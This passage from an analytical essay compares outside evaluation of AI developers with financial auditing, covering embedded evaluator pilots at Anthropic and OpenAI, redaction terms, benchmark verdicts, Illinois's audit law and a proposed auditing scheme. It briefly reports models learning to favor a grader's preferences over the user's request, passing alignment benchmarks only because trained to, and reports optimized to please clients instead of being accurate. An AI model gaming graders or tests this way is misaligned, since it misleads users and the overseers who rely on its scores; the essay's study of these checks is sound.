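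Nobody can impose such a rule today, and the nearest examples are voluntary. The Center for AI Safety kept people as the official judges of the index after it saw how its grader performed, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after finding broken tasks. Both found the problems through their own checks, and a developer has less reason to check when a lenient grader benefits its new model.

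Another obstacle is that every check on a grader takes an expert's time, whereas a bank gets about 250 observations a year from its market positions at almost no expense.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Since October 2026 outside evaluators have had closer access to two leading developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement that gives METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic wants evaluators to have relevant expertise and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

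A developer's right to redact can greatly limit what an outside evaluator publishes. METR spent from August to late October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still give its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted material. Redaction mattered less in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it lists, no redacted information was important to the conclusions.

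Financial auditors do not publish their evidence either. Readers of a bank's accounts see the auditor's opinion but not the working papers. But they have two assurances that METR's readers lack: the auditor has followed public standards, and PCAOB inspectors can read the papers.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research tests AI systems for scheming against their developers, Goodfire analyzes models' internal workings, and Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe the terms of those two pilots. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI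 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further details of Apollo Research's pilot.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks | Four months |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | A few models, selected alignment evaluations, past transcripts | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
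| Redactions | Set categories, which Anthropic applies | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto | No results on internal-only models | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. The unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee acts like a company's audit committee, which receives the auditor's findings before managers can edit them.

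OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the pilots fell far short of that promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to.

In early December, Apollo and OpenAI began to dispute Apollo's access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the work, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a finding. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating "one part of one model's training" as the full scope. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. A financial auditor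 whose client withholds records can refuse to give an opinion, which has serious consequences for the client. Apollo can describe the restriction publicly, but OpenAI faces no automatic penalty.

### Do the evaluators check the graders?

None of the announced assessments is meant to test the graders behind capability claims. OpenAI's pilots concern alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and safeguards. Transluce comes closest, because it will review how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. If an AI grader scores those evaluations, Transluce may find that grader's faults, but customers use other scores to choose between products.

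Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI suggests that the training graders deserve attention too. Apollo reports that as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favor the grader's preferences over the user's request.

METR's work at Anthropic did test one capability claim. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that in August Anthropic publicly said AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. An auditor might make the same kind of comment about a correct number that was described misleadingly.

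METR also analyzed a composite of many benchmark scores. In its main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. IFRS 13 requires banks to disclose this sort of sensitivity figure themselves, whereas here an outsider produced it.

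But Brinsa notes that METR worked from scores that Anthropic supplied and did not ask to run the unreleased models. Any mistake in grading the benchmarks would therefore have carried over into METR's estimate. METR was in the position of an auditor who has checked a bank's addition and the wording of its report, but not the value of any of its loans.

### What Illinois will require

A law signed in July 2026 made Illinois the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, must undergo an audit every year from 2028. The law resembles those of California and New York, which require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

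An audit under such a law will mainly concern safety. It would cover a grader if, for example, a developer relied on AI-graded tests to show that a model was not dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. It probably would not cover a rubric score in a product announcement, however many customers relied on that score.

### Benchmark reviews and audit opinions

Epoch AI has begun to publish verdicts on benchmarks themselves. In October 2026 Mantell and Stewart announced that Epoch had graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and that the information provided for four others was not enough for a verdict. These grades look much like the opinions an auditor can give on a company's accounts.

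| Audit opinion | Meaning | Epoch's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects | Verified |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a stated problem | None |
| Adverse | The accounts as a whole are not fair | Flawed |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence | Not enough information |

The last three opinions are rare for listed companies because the SEC generally does not accept accounts that carry one. A benchmark's publisher faces no automatic penalty for withholding its records, which may be why half of these eight benchmarks received no verdict. Epoch's reviews also cover the test rather than any developer's result on it, so a verified benchmark can still yield an unreliable score if a developer changes the grader or picks the best of several runs.

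METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to audit opinions, since they judge a company's own claims. METR (2026) found in May that a February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research. This finding resembles an adverse opinion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version and issued an updated review covering the changes. If Anthropic made those changes, METR obtained a correction, which many auditors in Cannon and Bedard's study did not get from their clients.

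METR gave something more like a qualified opinion on the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### A plan for auditing AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a full audit system for the leading developers. Auditors would use deep access to non-public information to verify companies' safety and security claims, and would check their practices against relevant standards. Some contributors are from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from such a system.

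The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At Level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the whole organization. The leading companies should reach it soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. The four levels grade the audit, whereas Levels 1 to 3 in accounting grade the inputs to a value, so a rigorous audit could cover a score that rests entirely on an AI grader.

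Audits are weak against deliberate fraud, and under the proposal auditors would be able to rule out material deception by the company only at Level 4. Below that level, a developer might hide a lenient grader by supplying a clean set of logs. Traders at Credit Suisse hid losses even though the bank had control staff, an outside auditor and market prices for comparison. AI auditors often have no counterpart to those prices.

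Several parts of the plan address problems already seen in accounting. Auditors would set their own metrics instead of only validating the company's, as too many of the auditors in Griffith and colleagues' interviews did. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. Findings would lapse when their assumptions stopped holding, which suits a grader that may not stay calibrated on the next model. Brundage and colleagues also want a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation.

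The plan covers misuse, unintended behavior, information security and wider social harms. Unintended behavior includes unreliable performance that harms users, so an auditor could have reason to examine a capability score. But the plan's main purpose is not to check such scores for customers and investors.

### The case against copying financial audit

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that auditors have little to verify yet. Companies do not make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure it. Models may do well on alignment benchmarks only because training taught them to pass. On this view, developers should publish their evidence so that researchers can work out standards before anyone certifies compliance.

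A bank's auditor has a definition of fair value to work from. The risk of losing control of AI has no equivalent definition, so Cotra's objection is strong there. The objection is weaker for many capability scores. "Clients would accept 41 percent of this work" is a definite claim, and an outsider could test it by paying experts to judge 100 randomly drawn deliverables. But "The system writes better reports" is as hard to audit as a safety claim, because clients disagree about what makes a report good.

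Outside evaluators may also lack independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. The essay is deliberately harsh, and METR's critical reviews are evidence that it doesn't simply agree with Anthropic. Still, an evaluator that depends on a company for access could lose that access by offending the company.

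Outside challenge also needs funding. A bank pays the firm that audits it, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no money for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Refusing fees removes one conflict of interest but leaves the work dependent on donors, who may not want to finance annual audits of an entire industry. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay. One possibility is a compulsory levy on all large developers, similar to the fees from listed companies and brokers that fund the PCAOB. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding.

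### Customers who pay by result

AIG could overrule its auditor's doubts for a while, but not Goldman Sachs's demands for cash. Similarly, the strongest challenge to an AI score might come from someone who loses money when the score is wrong. Payment by result puts a laboratory in that position. If a laboratory sells 1,000 reports at $100 for each one the client accepts, and its grader passes 60 percent, it may expect $60,000. If clients accept only half, it receives $50,000 and has a financial reason to investigate the $10,000 shortfall.

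Some sellers already charge this way. In 2023 Intercom, which makes customer service software, priced its AI agent Fin at 99 cents per resolved query. But a query could count as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help, so Intercom could charge the same 99 cents whether the customer was satisfied or gave up in frustration. The definition of a result therefore needs as much scrutiny as a grader's rubric.

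The paying customer is also biased. Goldman gained from low marks on AIG's securities, and a client similarly gains by rejecting a good report and using it anyway. A contract can limit this by letting a neutral expert rule on a sample of rejections. Large clients can afford such a clause more easily than someone who buys one report.

Even honest acceptances would inform other buyers only if the seller published them. If the seller trained its system on them, the system would learn to produce reports that clients accept. Those reports might become more pleasing to read without becoming more accurate, because clients notice clumsy writing at once but notice an invented source much later, if at all. A client that held back part of the price for six months could at least refuse to pay the rest if it found an invented source in that time.
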